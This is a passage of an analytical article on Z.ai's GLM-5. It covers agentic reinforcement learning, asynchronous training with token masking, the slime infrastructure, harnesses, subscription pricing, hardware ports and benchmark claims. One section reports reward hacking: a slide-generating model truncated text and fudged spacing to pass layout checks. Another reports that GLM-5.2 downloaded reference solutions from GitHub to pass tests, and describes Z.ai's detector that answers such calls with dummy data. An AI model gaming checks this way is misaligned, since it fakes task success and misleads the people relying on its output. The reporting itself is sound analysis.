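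The second pipeline starts from web pages about code. A classifier removes low-quality pages, and Z.ai samples the rest to balance topics and difficulty. A coding agent writes a task based on each page, runs a validation script on it, and revises the task until it passes. Because the same agent writes the task and makes the first check, a misunderstanding of the page may well end up in both the description and the tests. A task built from a GitHub issue is safer in this respect because the developer's fix shows that a solution exists.

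Agentic RL also included web search. Z.ai built a network of facts from more than two million web pages and used it to generate questions that require several linked facts. It discarded any question that a model without tools answered correctly in at least one of eight attempts, and any that an early search agent could solve in a few steps. Another agent then checked the remaining answers against the evidence and rejected questions with more than one correct answer.

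### Why one slow attempt leaves GPUs idle

Attempts at real software tasks vary enormously in length. Imagine eight machines that each make one attempt. Seven finish in 10 minutes, but the eighth has to compile a large project several times and takes two hours. In synchronous training, the model can't update until every attempt is in. The machines have then worked for 190 of the 960 machine-minutes available, so they have been idle for 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

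Z.ai avoids the wait by using separate GPUs to generate attempts and to train the model. The generating GPUs start new attempts continuously. When enough attempts have finished, a batch goes to the training GPUs, which adjust the model's parameters. Each time the training GPUs complete a set number of adjustments, they send the new version back to the generating GPUs, and Z.ai resets the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past adjustments.

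Z.ai's coordinating program, the Multi-Task Rollout Orchestrator, manages more than 1,000 attempts at once. Each kind of task runs as a separate service with its own tools and scoring, and the orchestrator controls how many attempts come from each. Without this control, quick tasks would fill the batches and long ones would be under-represented.

The disadvantage of asynchronous training is that the model learns from attempts made by older versions of itself. An attempt may begin with version 12 and end with version 15, and the training GPUs may have reached version 17 by the time they use it. The current model may no longer make the mistakes in that attempt, or may rarely choose the actions that worked, so an update based on it can push the model in the wrong direction.

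The mix of model versions within an attempt depends on how the training software handles new weights. According to *Li2SAO* (2026), the original version of slime, Z.ai's reinforcement learning software, cuts off any response in progress when new weights arrive. An agent's attempt consists of many responses, so it can still contain work from several model versions. *Li2SAO* modifies slime to load new weights between steps of a running attempt.

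### Keeping exact token records

Z.ai's first remedy addresses errors in recovering the tokens the model wrote. Many systems return an attempt as text, which the training program splits into tokens again, and the new tokens can differ from the originals. For example, the model might write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able", but the training program might read it as one. Training would then adjust the probability of a token the model never chose, and every later token would be off by one position.

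Z.ai therefore uses a component that intercepts every request from an agent and records the token IDs as the model produces them. The trainer receives exactly those tokens. This method, which the team calls "token-in-token-out", also saves time because pieces of an attempt can go to the trainer without being converted to text and back.

### The importance ratio and two-sided masking

The second remedy gives less influence to tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. For each token, Z.ai computes an importance ratio (the report's equation 4):

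rₜ(θ) = exp(log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − log π_rollout(aₜ|sₜ))

Here aₜ is the token and sₜ is everything before it. π_θ is the current model's probability for the token, and π_rollout is the probability when the token was generated. Subtracting logarithms and taking the exponential is the same as dividing, so the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one, and it equals 1 when the probability has not changed.

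Equation 5 keeps the ratio if it lies between two limits and otherwise replaces it with zero:

f(x) = x if 1 − ε_l < x < 1 + ε_h, and 0 otherwise

Equation 3 combines this with the advantage to give the quantity that training tries to increase, averaged over all tokens:

L(θ) = average of f(rₜ(θ)) · Âₜ · log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

The product of f and the advantage determines how strongly training pushes the token's probability up or down. The following example uses invented probabilities and limits of 0.5 and 2, with the advantages from the spreadsheet bug:

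| Token | Probability when written | Probability now | Ratio | Push in a passing attempt (+0.75) | Push in a failing attempt (−0.25) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | +0.94 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.50 | 0 | 0 |

Token A has changed little, so it contributes to training. Tokens B and C fall outside the limits and have no effect, whether the attempt passed or failed.

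Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method this one derives from, masks only one side at a time. With the same limits, it would ignore only C in a passing attempt and only B in a failing one. In the failing attempt, C would get a push of −0.88, nearly three times as strong as the push on A. A few outdated tokens with very large ratios could therefore dominate an update. The two-sided mask prevents this but also discards some useful information. Token B, for example, comes from a successful attempt, and the current model has become much less likely to write it, so training on it might have helped.

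PPO also compares the current model with a fixed earlier version. In asynchronous training, that would require storing many earlier versions and tracking which one generated each token. Z.ai avoids this by saving each token's probability when the model generates it. According to the report, this introduces some bias, which it calls "controlled".

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three equations on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. It set the limits at 0.2 and 4 for programming, which would have kept all three tokens in the table, and at 0.7 and 6 for mathematics. The mask therefore seems to work with quite generous limits and to remove mainly extreme cases.

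### Outdated attempts and crashed containers

Besides masking single tokens, Z.ai discards whole attempts that are too old. It records which versions of the model contributed to each attempt and drops the attempt if the oldest is more than τ versions behind the current one. If τ were four, for example, an attempt that began with version 12 would be dropped once the trainer reached version 17, even if version 16 had written most of it.

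This rule affects long attempts most, because the model changes more while they run. That conflicts somewhat with the training's goal of making the model better at long tasks. A higher limit would keep more long attempts but make training less stable.

Some attempts fail because a container crashes, which has nothing to do with the model's work. Scoring these attempts as failures would teach the model to avoid actions that may have been good. Z.ai records the reason for each failure and removes attempts that fail because of the environment.

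The method needs the group's average reward, but removing attempts leaves gaps in the group. If more than half of the attempts are valid, Z.ai fills the gaps with repeats of valid ones; otherwise, it drops the whole group. For example, it adds three repeats to a group of eight with five valid attempts, but drops the group if only four are valid.

Repeats can distort the average. If two of the five valid attempts passed, their average is 0.4. Adding three repeated failures lowers the group's average to 0.25, while adding two repeated passes and a repeated failure raises it to 0.5. The distortion matters little if crashes are rare, and the model can still learn from a group with three crashes.

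### Why a top-k operator made training collapse

GLM-5's sparse attention caused another mismatch through its top-k operator, which selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest indexer scores. The fastest GPU versions of this operator are non-deterministic, so they can select slightly different tokens for the same input, for instance when several tokens have nearly equal scores.

This hardly matters in ordinary use, but it does in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the attempt and another recomputes the probability of every token to train on it. If the two select different earlier tokens, they get different probabilities even with identical weights. The importance ratio then moves away from 1, and training responds as if the model had changed.

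Z.ai found that non-deterministic operators made performance drop drastically after only a few steps. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, also fell sharply. Training became stable after the team switched to torch.topk, a standard routine that is slightly slower but always gives the same result for the same input. The team also froze the indexer during reinforcement learning so that the selection rule would not change.

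Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem, because the two programs may send the same token to different experts. The usual solution is to record the choice of experts and replay it during training. Recording the indexer's choices would take far more storage. A 200,000-token attempt, with up to 2,048 selections per token, would need about 400 million entries per layer, and GLM-5 has nearly 80 layers.

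### Making slime faster

All of Z.ai's reinforcement learning runs on slime. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* describes how slime connects Megatron, which does the training, with SGLang, which generates attempts at the tasks. Agent programs reach the model through ordinary web requests, so Z.ai can add a new kind of task without changing the training code.

Much of the work on slime aims to shorten the slowest attempts. The generating GPUs use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster, and the model drafts several tokens at a time. Some machines process prompts and others generate answers, because a long prompt from one agent could otherwise interrupt another agent's answer. All requests from the same agent go to the same group of GPUs, which has already stored the computations for the earlier part of the attempt. Each server regularly signals that it is running, and slime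 redirects work away from any that stop responding.

Z.ai had already used slime for GLM-4.5, although the *GLM-5* repository calls it "a novel asynchronous RL infrastructure". The technical report says that GLM-5 relies on slime's capabilities "rather than introducing new system components". The newer parts seem to be the fuller separation of generation from training and the methods for handling outdated attempts. By November 2026, *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) listed slime among commonly used reinforcement learning frameworks.

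Z.ai has kept improving the system. According to SemiAnalysis, the company reports that training for GLM-5.3 processed more than 2.3 times as much work in the same time, and that the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities fell to about one ten-millionth. With a difference that small, an importance ratio far from 1 almost certainly comes from a change in the model rather than a mismatch between the programs.

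### Reward hacking in slides

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better. The *GLM-5* report gives an example from presentation slides, which the model writes as HTML, the code behind web pages. Z.ai trained a specialised version of the model on this task, then used its best output as training data for the main model.

The reward had three levels. The first checked that the slide's code used sensible fonts, colours and spacing, and that it did not repeat images or include images that did not exist. The second rendered the slide and measured the size and position of each element. The third checked the rendered slide for visual faults, such as odd areas of empty space.

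The model found ways to satisfy the measurements without improving the slides. When a slide had too much text, it cut some off so that the content appeared to fit. It also manipulated the spacing to get acceptable measurements. Z.ai then changed the program that displays the slides so that these tricks no longer earned a reward.

The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%, and far fewer pages overflowed. Human judges preferred GLM-5 to GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons overall, including 60% for content, 57.5% for layout and 65% for appearance. The human judgments suggest that the slides got better for readers, but Z.ai did not compare slides from before and after the repair, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from closing the loopholes. GLM-4.5 was also two versions older than GLM-4.7. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, which is what 40 comparisons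 would give. If there were only 40, judges preferred GLM-5 in 27 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

Software tests have loopholes too. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about GLM-5.2, describes how an agent can pass a test by downloading the reference solution from GitHub. GLM-5.2 took such shortcuts more often in training than GLM-5.1 had. Z.ai added rules that flag suspicious tool calls and a language model that decides whether each flagged call is a shortcut. If it is, the agent receives dummy data and the attempt continues. This handles known kinds of cheating, but a more capable model may well find others.

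### How much did each method help?

The *GLM-5* report credits its new training algorithms with "directly contributing to our dominance in real-world coding scenarios", but it includes no ablation (an experiment that removes one method and measures what changes) to support this. Z.ai compared several kinds of attention in this way, but it did not publish coding scores with and without agentic RL, masking, or most of the environments. Even a table of scores after each training stage would have helped separate the effect of these methods from the effects of the bigger model and the additional data.

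Experiments by Hou and colleagues fill part of the gap. The two lead authors were interns at Z.ai, and their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), was later used to train GLM-5.2. With the group method and its usual one-sided limits, training collapsed after about 160 steps, but it remained stable with the two-sided mask. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 80.4% before reinforcement learning, 84.2% with the one-sided limits just before the collapse, and 93.5% with the two-sided mask.

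This is good evidence that masking makes asynchronous training more stable, but the evidence that it improves programming is weaker. The small model solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 27.0% after training with groups and the mask, and 29.8% after training with SAO. Hou and colleagues give no score for groups without the mask, so the mask's own effect on programming is unknown. A model 25 times the size, trained on different data, could also gain much more or much less than the four percentage points this one gained with groups and the mask.

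SAO makes one attempt per task instead of a group. Asynchronous training with groups still involves some waiting, because the method can't compute an average until the slowest attempt finishes. Meanwhile, the quick attempts become outdated. SAO uses each attempt as soon as it finishes. Without a group average, it needs a second model, called a value model, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. The value model makes an estimate for each token, so it can in principle distinguish a good step from a bad one within the same attempt.

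The value model has to be accurate, because its errors distort the main model's training. Hou and colleagues update it twice for every update of the main model, and freeze its attention layers because training them was unstable. When they replaced the value model with the average of the eight most recent rewards for the same task, the score on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO's lead over groups with the mask was 2.8 points, or 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The switch away from groups in GLM-5.2 therefore suggests that the method Z.ai used for GLM-5 could be improved, though probably not by much on this kind of task.

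GLM-5.3 provides better evidence than GLM-5 about post-training, the training done after the base model. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a bigger model can't explain its gains, as it might for GLM-5. The *GLM-5.3* model card attributes "every gain" to post-training, including a 50% improvement on Z.ai's internal coding benchmark. But Z.ai also changed the tasks, so the gains don't show which method was responsible. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), AI agents built the new environments, a judge agent checked that each task could be solved, and some tasks took days to complete.

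## The tools around the model

A language model can only produce tokens. GLM-5 can write the command that runs a project's tests, but another program has to run the command, save files and pass error messages back to the model. During training, Z.ai's environments did this. In ordinary use, a program called a harness does it, and also controls which files the model can change and when a person has to approve an action.

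### One request through a harness

Suppose the owner of an online shop types "let customers enter a discount code at checkout". The harness adds its own instructions and a description of each tool, then sends everything to the model. GLM-5 replies with some reasoning and a request to search the project for the word "total". It writes this request as text in a fixed format, so the program that runs the model has to recognise it and convert it into data the harness can use. The launch commands on the model card, *GLM-5*, switch on a converter that does this, apparently the one GLM-4.7 uses.

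The harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model requests two of the files, finds the function that totals an order, and writes new lines for it, which the harness saves. The model then requests a test run. Of 52 tests, 51 pass and one fails with the message "refund 50.00, paid 40.00", because the refund code recalculates the price without the discount. The model reads the refund file, changes it to use the amount the customer paid, and requests another test run. All 52 pass, so the model writes a short summary without a tool request, and the harness returns control to the owner.

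This small job takes at least eight calls to the model. Z.ai estimates in *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) that a typical prompt takes 15 to 20.

The model stores nothing between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation each time. If the first call contains 20,000 tokens and each of the next 19 adds 2,000, the model receives 780,000 tokens in total, of which only 58,000 are new. Providers charge less for the repeated tokens, which they have already processed. Without this discount, long agent tasks would cost several times as much.

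### The chat site, the API and other companies' harnesses

At launch, people could try GLM-5 on Z.ai's chat site, where Z.ai provides the harness. The site's agent mode produces finished documents as .docx, .pdf and .xlsx files, so a user can ask for a budget and get a spreadsheet to download.

Developers who have their own harness can use the API, which lets one program send requests to another. Z.ai's *Pricing* page lists GLM-5's prices per million tokens as $1.00 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $3.20 for output. At those prices, the 20-call request above would cost about 23 cents if the model wrote 10,000 tokens, or 81 cents without caching. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 cost five times as much for input and nearly eight times as much for output, but that GLM-5 was expensive for a Chinese model.

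CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) reports that API prices rose by between 67% and 100% at GLM-5's launch. The 67% matches the difference between GLM-4.7's input price of $0.60 and GLM-5's $1.00. Z.ai still listed GLM-4.7 at $0.60 months later, so the rise seems to reflect GLM-5's higher price rather than an increase for GLM-4.7. GLM-5.1 then cost $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Z.ai charges the same for GLM-5.4, according to *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

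Programmers can also keep a harness they already use. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, but Z.ai accepts requests in the same format, so a user only has to change the address and the access key. GLM-5 also works in OpenCode, which is open source, and in Cline, Roo Code and Kilo Code, which add an agent to a code editor. OpenClaw is a more general agent that can do office and personal tasks as well as programming.

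This makes GLM-5 easy to try, but it also means its users don't all have the same product, because each harness has its own instructions, tools and rules for shortening a long conversation. Benchmark scores also vary with the harness.

### ZCode

Z.ai also has its own harness, a desktop program called ZCode. It was in use by April 2026, when Bitdoze's *Z Code Review* described its file manager, terminal, browser preview and agent chat. Most news coverage came in July, when Z.ai promoted it alongside GLM-5.2. TechCentral.ie's *Chinese Z.ai launches ZCode, challenges Cursor and Claude Code* (2026) treats the July promotion as the launch.

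ZCode has no traditional code editor. According to *Z.ai Debuts ZCode to Compete with GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic*, the user describes a task and the agent plans it, changes the code and runs tests with limited intervention. The download is free, and users can connect other companies' models with their own access keys. In *A deep dive into ZCode*, a developer tried it with GLM-5.3 on a website with more than 1,700 posts and found that it suggested useful improvements.

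ZCode asks the user to confirm sensitive commands by default. Techzine reports that users can control a running agent from a phone through WeChat, Feishu or Telegram. In August, Z.ai added subagents (helpers that take on parts of a task), long-running goals and tasks that run at idle times. It also announced that ZCode had reached one million users, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱：ZCode全面升级 GLM Coding Plan全体用户额度已于今天13:00统一重置*, though that figure doesn't measure how many people rely on it for serious work.

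Z.ai's definition of agentic engineering leaves out the supervisor, but its own program gives the user that role. The same model can work under close supervision or almost none, depending on the permissions the user sets. But a confirmation prompt is a weak form of Osmani's review. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but a person who approves every command may still not understand how the refund code works.

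### What the Coding Plan costs

The GLM Coding Plan is a monthly subscription for using Z.ai's models in programming tools. It predates GLM-5, and Z.ai first sold it largely on price. Barchart's *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan* reproduces a press release promising that the plan's most expensive tier offers three times the usage of a comparable Claude subscription.

On 12 February 2026, the day GLM-5 officially launched, Z.ai raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, Reuters). CnTechPost puts the increase at 30% to 60%. Prices then roughly doubled around the release of GLM-5.1, according to *Z.ai’s GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach*.

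The table below combines March prices from vibecodehq (2026), July prices before discounts from HyScaler's *GLM’s Coding Plan*, and October allowances from Z.ai's *Overview*. The last column estimates how many 20-call requests, like the one above, a subscriber could make in a week with GLM-5.3. The lower number is for peak hours and the higher one is for other times, when each request uses half as much of the allowance.

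| Tier | Monthly price, March | Monthly price, July | Weekly credits, October | 20-call requests per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lite | $10 | $18 | 10,000 | 50–110 |
| Pro | $30 | $72 | 60,000 | 320–640 |
| Max | $80 | $160 | 140,000 | 750–1,500 |

Z.ai introduced credits on 30 July. To calculate the credits for a GLM-5.3 request, it multiplies new input tokens by 6.9, cached input by 1.7 and output by 24, then divides the sum by 10,000. The sample request uses about 187 credits, two thirds of them for cached text that the harness sends repeatedly. At peak times, a Lite subscriber would also reach a five-hour limit after about ten such requests. The earlier Lite plan allowed roughly 400 prompts a week, though Z.ai warned that the real number depended on the size of the project. Each prompt to GLM-5.2 counted as three at peak times.

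Ma (2026) reported in September, in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*, that the monthly price of the Pro tier in China had risen from 149 to 538 yuan. The allowances also changed, so the new price, 3.6 times the old one, is not for the same service. Still, GLM-5's low launch price is a poor guide to what a subscription costs now.

Subscribers may use the plan only in tools that Z.ai supports, according to its *Usage Policy*. They also have little control over which model they get, because Z.ai redirects requests for older models to newer ones. By June it was sending requests for GLM-5 to GLM-5.2, according to the price tracker token-plan.pages.dev. The newer model is probably better at most tasks, but a team that had tested its work with GLM-5 would have to test it again.

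### Running the open weights

Anyone who needs GLM-5 itself can download and keep it, but its size makes this difficult. The full-precision version takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison, because it stores each of the 744 billion parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes. Z.ai also provides an 8-bit version about half that size.

The model card gives launch commands for vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that load a model and answer requests from many users at once. Both commands split the model across eight GPUs. The full-precision weights take up about 189 gigabytes per GPU, and the vLLM command limits the program to 85% of each GPU's memory. Each GPU would therefore need more than 220 gigabytes, which only recent, expensive chips have. The 8-bit weights take up about 94 gigabytes per GPU, so they fit on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. With the 85%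 limit, that leaves about 26 gigabytes per GPU for everything else.

Part of this remaining memory holds the model's record of each conversation. Umans' *GLM-5 vs Kimi-K2.5* estimates that a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 6 gibibytes with GLM-5, compared with 23 for GLM-4.7. At that length, 100 agents running at once would take 625 gibibytes instead of 2.3 terabytes. The difference must come mainly from multi-latent attention, because sparse attention, which Umans credits, saves computation rather than memory. So although GLM-5 is harder to load than GLM-4.7, each additional agent takes less memory.

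SCRP, a Hong Kong university's computing service, was offering experimental access to GLM-5 by 19 February, about a week after the model's release. *GLM-5; maintenance on Feb. 20* (2026) warns users that GLM-5 runs much slower than GLM-4.7, because it is larger, tends to think longer, and was running on software not yet optimised for it. GLM-5 took 120 seconds to solve a simple Mathematical Olympiad problem. Such delays would matter far more for an agent that needs 20 calls than for a person asking one question.

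Most small teams will find it easier to rent the model from another host. Google Cloud's *GLM-5* page, for example, lists it with the full context window. If Z.ai raises its prices or its service fails, users can switch to another host, which they couldn't do if only one company held the weights.

Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own tasks. Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists two programs for this: slime, which Z.ai used for its own reinforcement learning, and ms-swift. A company could in principle turn its past bugs and tests into training environments for GLM-5. Few will do this with such a large model, because training it takes much more memory than running it.

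### Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips

The GLM-5 Team adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Its technical report, *GLM-5*, describes the Ascend work in detail.

Z.ai fit the model on one Huawei machine, the Atlas 800T A3, by using quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save space. It reduced the experts' weights to 4 bits each and kept attention and the other standard layers at 8 bits. Because the experts contain most of the parameters, the weights shrank from about 1.5 terabytes to around 400 gigabytes.

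A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization has to round the original weights. One unusually large number makes the rounding errors bigger, because the 16 values must then cover a wide range, with big gaps between them. Z.ai used QuaRot, a method that transforms the numbers to make extreme values less of a problem. It reports no significant loss of accuracy, but gives no scores for the 4-bit version alongside that claim. Long programming tasks would be a good test, since small errors could add up over many steps.

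Z.ai also rewrote several of the model's basic operations for Ascend. One new routine combines the indexer's scoring with the selection of the top tokens, so the chip can compute while it fetches data from memory. Another merges 13 small steps that prepare data for attention. The serving software prepares the next step while it copies results from the last one, so the chip spends less time waiting.

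According to Z.ai, one Chinese machine now performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves deployment costs for long sequences. The report doesn't name the GPUs in the comparison or give speeds or prices, so outsiders can't check these claims. All this work concerns running GLM-5 rather than training it.

### Shortages and complaints

Z.ai was short of computing power even before GLM-5. In January, after GLM-4.7 attracted many new users, it cut daily sales of new Coding Plan subscriptions by 80%, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). GLM-5 made the shortage worse. CnTechPost reported on 16 February that users faced queues, delays and stuttering responses, although Z.ai had expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times. The company appealed to chip makers and owners of computing centres for help.

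Z.ai gave Max subscribers full access to GLM-5 first, limited Pro subscribers' access at busy times, and made Lite subscribers wait until after the Chinese New Year for off-peak access. Many had expected the new model immediately. Later in February, Z.ai apologised for unclear rules, a slow rollout and a badly designed upgrade process for existing users. It offered refunds to affected Lite and Pro subscribers, according to Zhong in *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan*.

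More worryingly, users reported garbled text, repetition and strange characters when GLM-5 models worked on complex programming tasks. Z.ai responded with a technical post called "Scaling Pain", which traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates to 30 April. openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises the post as an account of faults under heavy load, when Z.ai's servers were handling hundreds of millions of calls from coding agents every day.

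Such faults do more damage to an agent than to a chatbot. A person who gets a garbled answer can ask again, but an agent may build on the garbled text. Even rare faults add up over a long task. If, hypothetically, one call in 200 went wrong, a 20-call request would have a 90% chance of avoiding any fault, but a 400-call task would have only a 13% chance. Some disappointing results with GLM-5 that spring may therefore have come from Z.ai's servers rather than from the model.

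Z.ai reopened Coding Plan subscriptions on 31 July, after limiting sales at times because of demand. 吕 (2026) also reports in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* that the company had built a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips. By August, Z.ai had added more than 50,000 Chinese chips and had nearly 7 million registered API users, two million more than in early July, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026).

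The complaints continued. In October, Z.ai compensated some subscribers whose models had seemed to become less capable, according to 金融界's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026), a short AI-generated news item that doesn't explain the cause. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 to subscribers on 23 November, before opening the API or releasing the weights. It planned to open the API after a safety evaluation, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

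On 3 December, a day after the wider release, *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* listed Z.ai's own service as available 88.0% of the time, and five other hosts of the same model as available 99.1% to 100% of the time. For an agent that has to run for hours, the choice of host may matter as much as a few benchmark points, though one day is too short to judge a service.

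## Results on public benchmarks

Most of Z.ai's evidence at launch came from public benchmarks. Six of them test programming or tool use, and their tasks are quite different.

### What the tests ask

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The problems have the same form as Z.ai's training environments built from GitHub issues, and the model has to pass all the tests without seeing them. SWE-bench Multilingual has similar tasks in other programming languages.

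The command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.0 can involve work other than repairs. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reproduces a task from a later version of this test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with code that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. Hidden tests check both the answers and the speed.

CyberGym is a security benchmark in which the agent gets a program and a description of a known flaw in it, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once.

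The last two tests involve outside tools. MCP-Atlas is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to such tools. Its requests take several tool calls to answer, and Z.ai used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge the results. Tool-Decathlon has longer tasks in real applications, and a script checks whether the agent completed each one.

The table gives the percentage scores from Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5*, and the gains calculated from them. It also includes three tests that count towards Z.ai's "about 20%" average: τ²-Bench, in which the model serves a simulated customer; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; and BrowseComp, the web search test.

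| Test | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5's gain over GLM-4.7, points | Relative gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 6.6 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Terminus-2) | 41.0 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 15.2 | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Claude Code) | 32.8 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 23.4 | 71% |
| CyberGym | 23.5 | 43.2 | 50.6 | 19.7 | 84% |
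| MCP-Atlas | 52.0 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 15.8 | 30% |
| Tool-Decathlon | 23.8 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 15.4 | 65% |
| τ²-Bench | 87.4 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 2.3 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.8 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 5.7 | 23% |
| BrowseComp | 52.0 | 62.0 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 19% |

(The model card, also called *GLM-5*, gives 38.0% for Tool-Decathlon instead of 39.2%. The other scores in the table are the same in both.)

GLM-5 trails Claude Opus 4.5 on every programming test, by 1.7 to 7.4 points. GLM-4.7 trailed it by 7 to 27 points, so Z.ai's claim that its model was "approaching" Opus 4.5 is fair. The stronger claim, that the two are "comparable" on average, depends heavily on the web search test, BrowseComp. On the seven of Z.ai's eight tests scored as percentages, GLM-5 averages 65% and Opus 4.5 averages 63%. Without BrowseComp, Opus 4.5 leads 67% to 66%.

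### Working out the "about 20%"

Z.ai's average covers eight tests: the two versions of SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, MCP-Atlas, τ²-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending-machine business. The simplest way to get such a figure is to average the relative gains. With the Terminus-2 result for Terminal-Bench, the seven percentage-scored tests give:

(5.4 + 9.9 + 37.1 + 30.4 + 2.6 + 23.0 + 19.2) ÷ 7 = 18.2%

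The vending-machine balance rose by 86.5%, and including it raises the average change to 26.8%. That one result then accounts for about 40% of the sum of the percentage changes.

Z.ai also ran Humanity's Last Exam with tools and BrowseComp with context management. Scores rose from 42.8% to 50.4% on the first and from 67.5% to 75.9% on the second. With those two results, the average relative gain is 16.5% for seven tests and 25.3% for eight. The mean relative gain is therefore about 17% or 18% without Vending-Bench 2, and 25% to 27% with it. Replacing the result from the Terminus-2 harness with the one from Claude Code raises the seven-test average from 18% to 23%.

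"About 20%" is therefore a reasonable summary, and Z.ai could have justified a higher number. It could also have chosen more flattering tests, since the eight leave out CyberGym and Tool-Decathlon, which have two of the largest gains. Scores on the seven tests measured in percentages rose by only eight or nine percentage points on average.

The relative gains also vary widely around the average, from 3% on τ²-Bench and 5% on SWE-bench Verified to 37% or more on Terminal-Bench and 84% on CyberGym. This is partly because a higher starting score leaves less room for improvement. A model that scores 87% on τ²-Bench can improve by at most 15%, while one that scores 23.5% on CyberGym could more than quadruple its score.

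The improvements look more even when measured by the drop in failures. GLM-4.7 failed 26.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and GLM-5 failed 22.2%, which is 15% fewer. Failures fell by 18% on τ²-Bench, 26% on both CyberGym and Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2, and 33% on MCP-Atlas. The average drop over the seven tests is 20%. By this measure too, GLM-5 improved most at terminal and tool use, but by much less than the relative gains suggest.

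This pattern fits Z.ai's description of GLM-5. An agent that builds software has to run commands, read the output and use several tools in sequence, so gains on Terminal-Bench and MCP-Atlas are more relevant than another few points on SWE-bench Verified. The larger gains are also more certain. GLM-5 solved about 300 more tasks than GLM-4.7 on CyberGym, but only 20 more on SWE-bench Verified.

### How Z.ai ran the tests

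Z.ai ran GLM-5 on both versions of SWE-bench in OpenHands, with a prompt tailored to the model. Companies often do this, and a user who writes good instructions would also get better results, but it makes small differences between companies' models hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic also tune their setups, and Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% matches the record OpenAI quoted for this benchmark later that month.

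A separate leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified gives every model the same basic harness, with little more than a command line. According to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), Opus 4.5 came first there with 76.8%, and GLM-5 came sixth, just behind Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2%. Both GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in Z.ai's table, where GLM-5 leads by 77.8% to 76.2%.

Z.ai removed the time limits for Terminal-Bench in Claude Code, citing "generation speed" in the model card, so the server may have been too slow for GLM-5 to finish some tasks in time. Removing the limits makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but less sense for predicting how useful it will be to someone waiting for the result. Z.ai doesn't say whether it also removed them for GLM-4.7. If it didn't, part of the 71% gain in Claude Code comes from the extra time. The Terminus-2 runs had a two-hour limit,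 so the 37% gain is the safer figure.

Z.ai also found ambiguous instructions in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published a corrected version. GLM-5 scored 60.7% on it with Terminus-2 and 61.1% in Claude Code, compared with 56.2% on the original in both. The technical report describes these results as better than Claude Opus 4.5's, but the Opus 4.5 scores, 59.3% and 57.9%, come from the original version. Clearer instructions would presumably help Opus 4.5 too, so only the original scores are fairly comparable, and Opus 4.5 leads on those.

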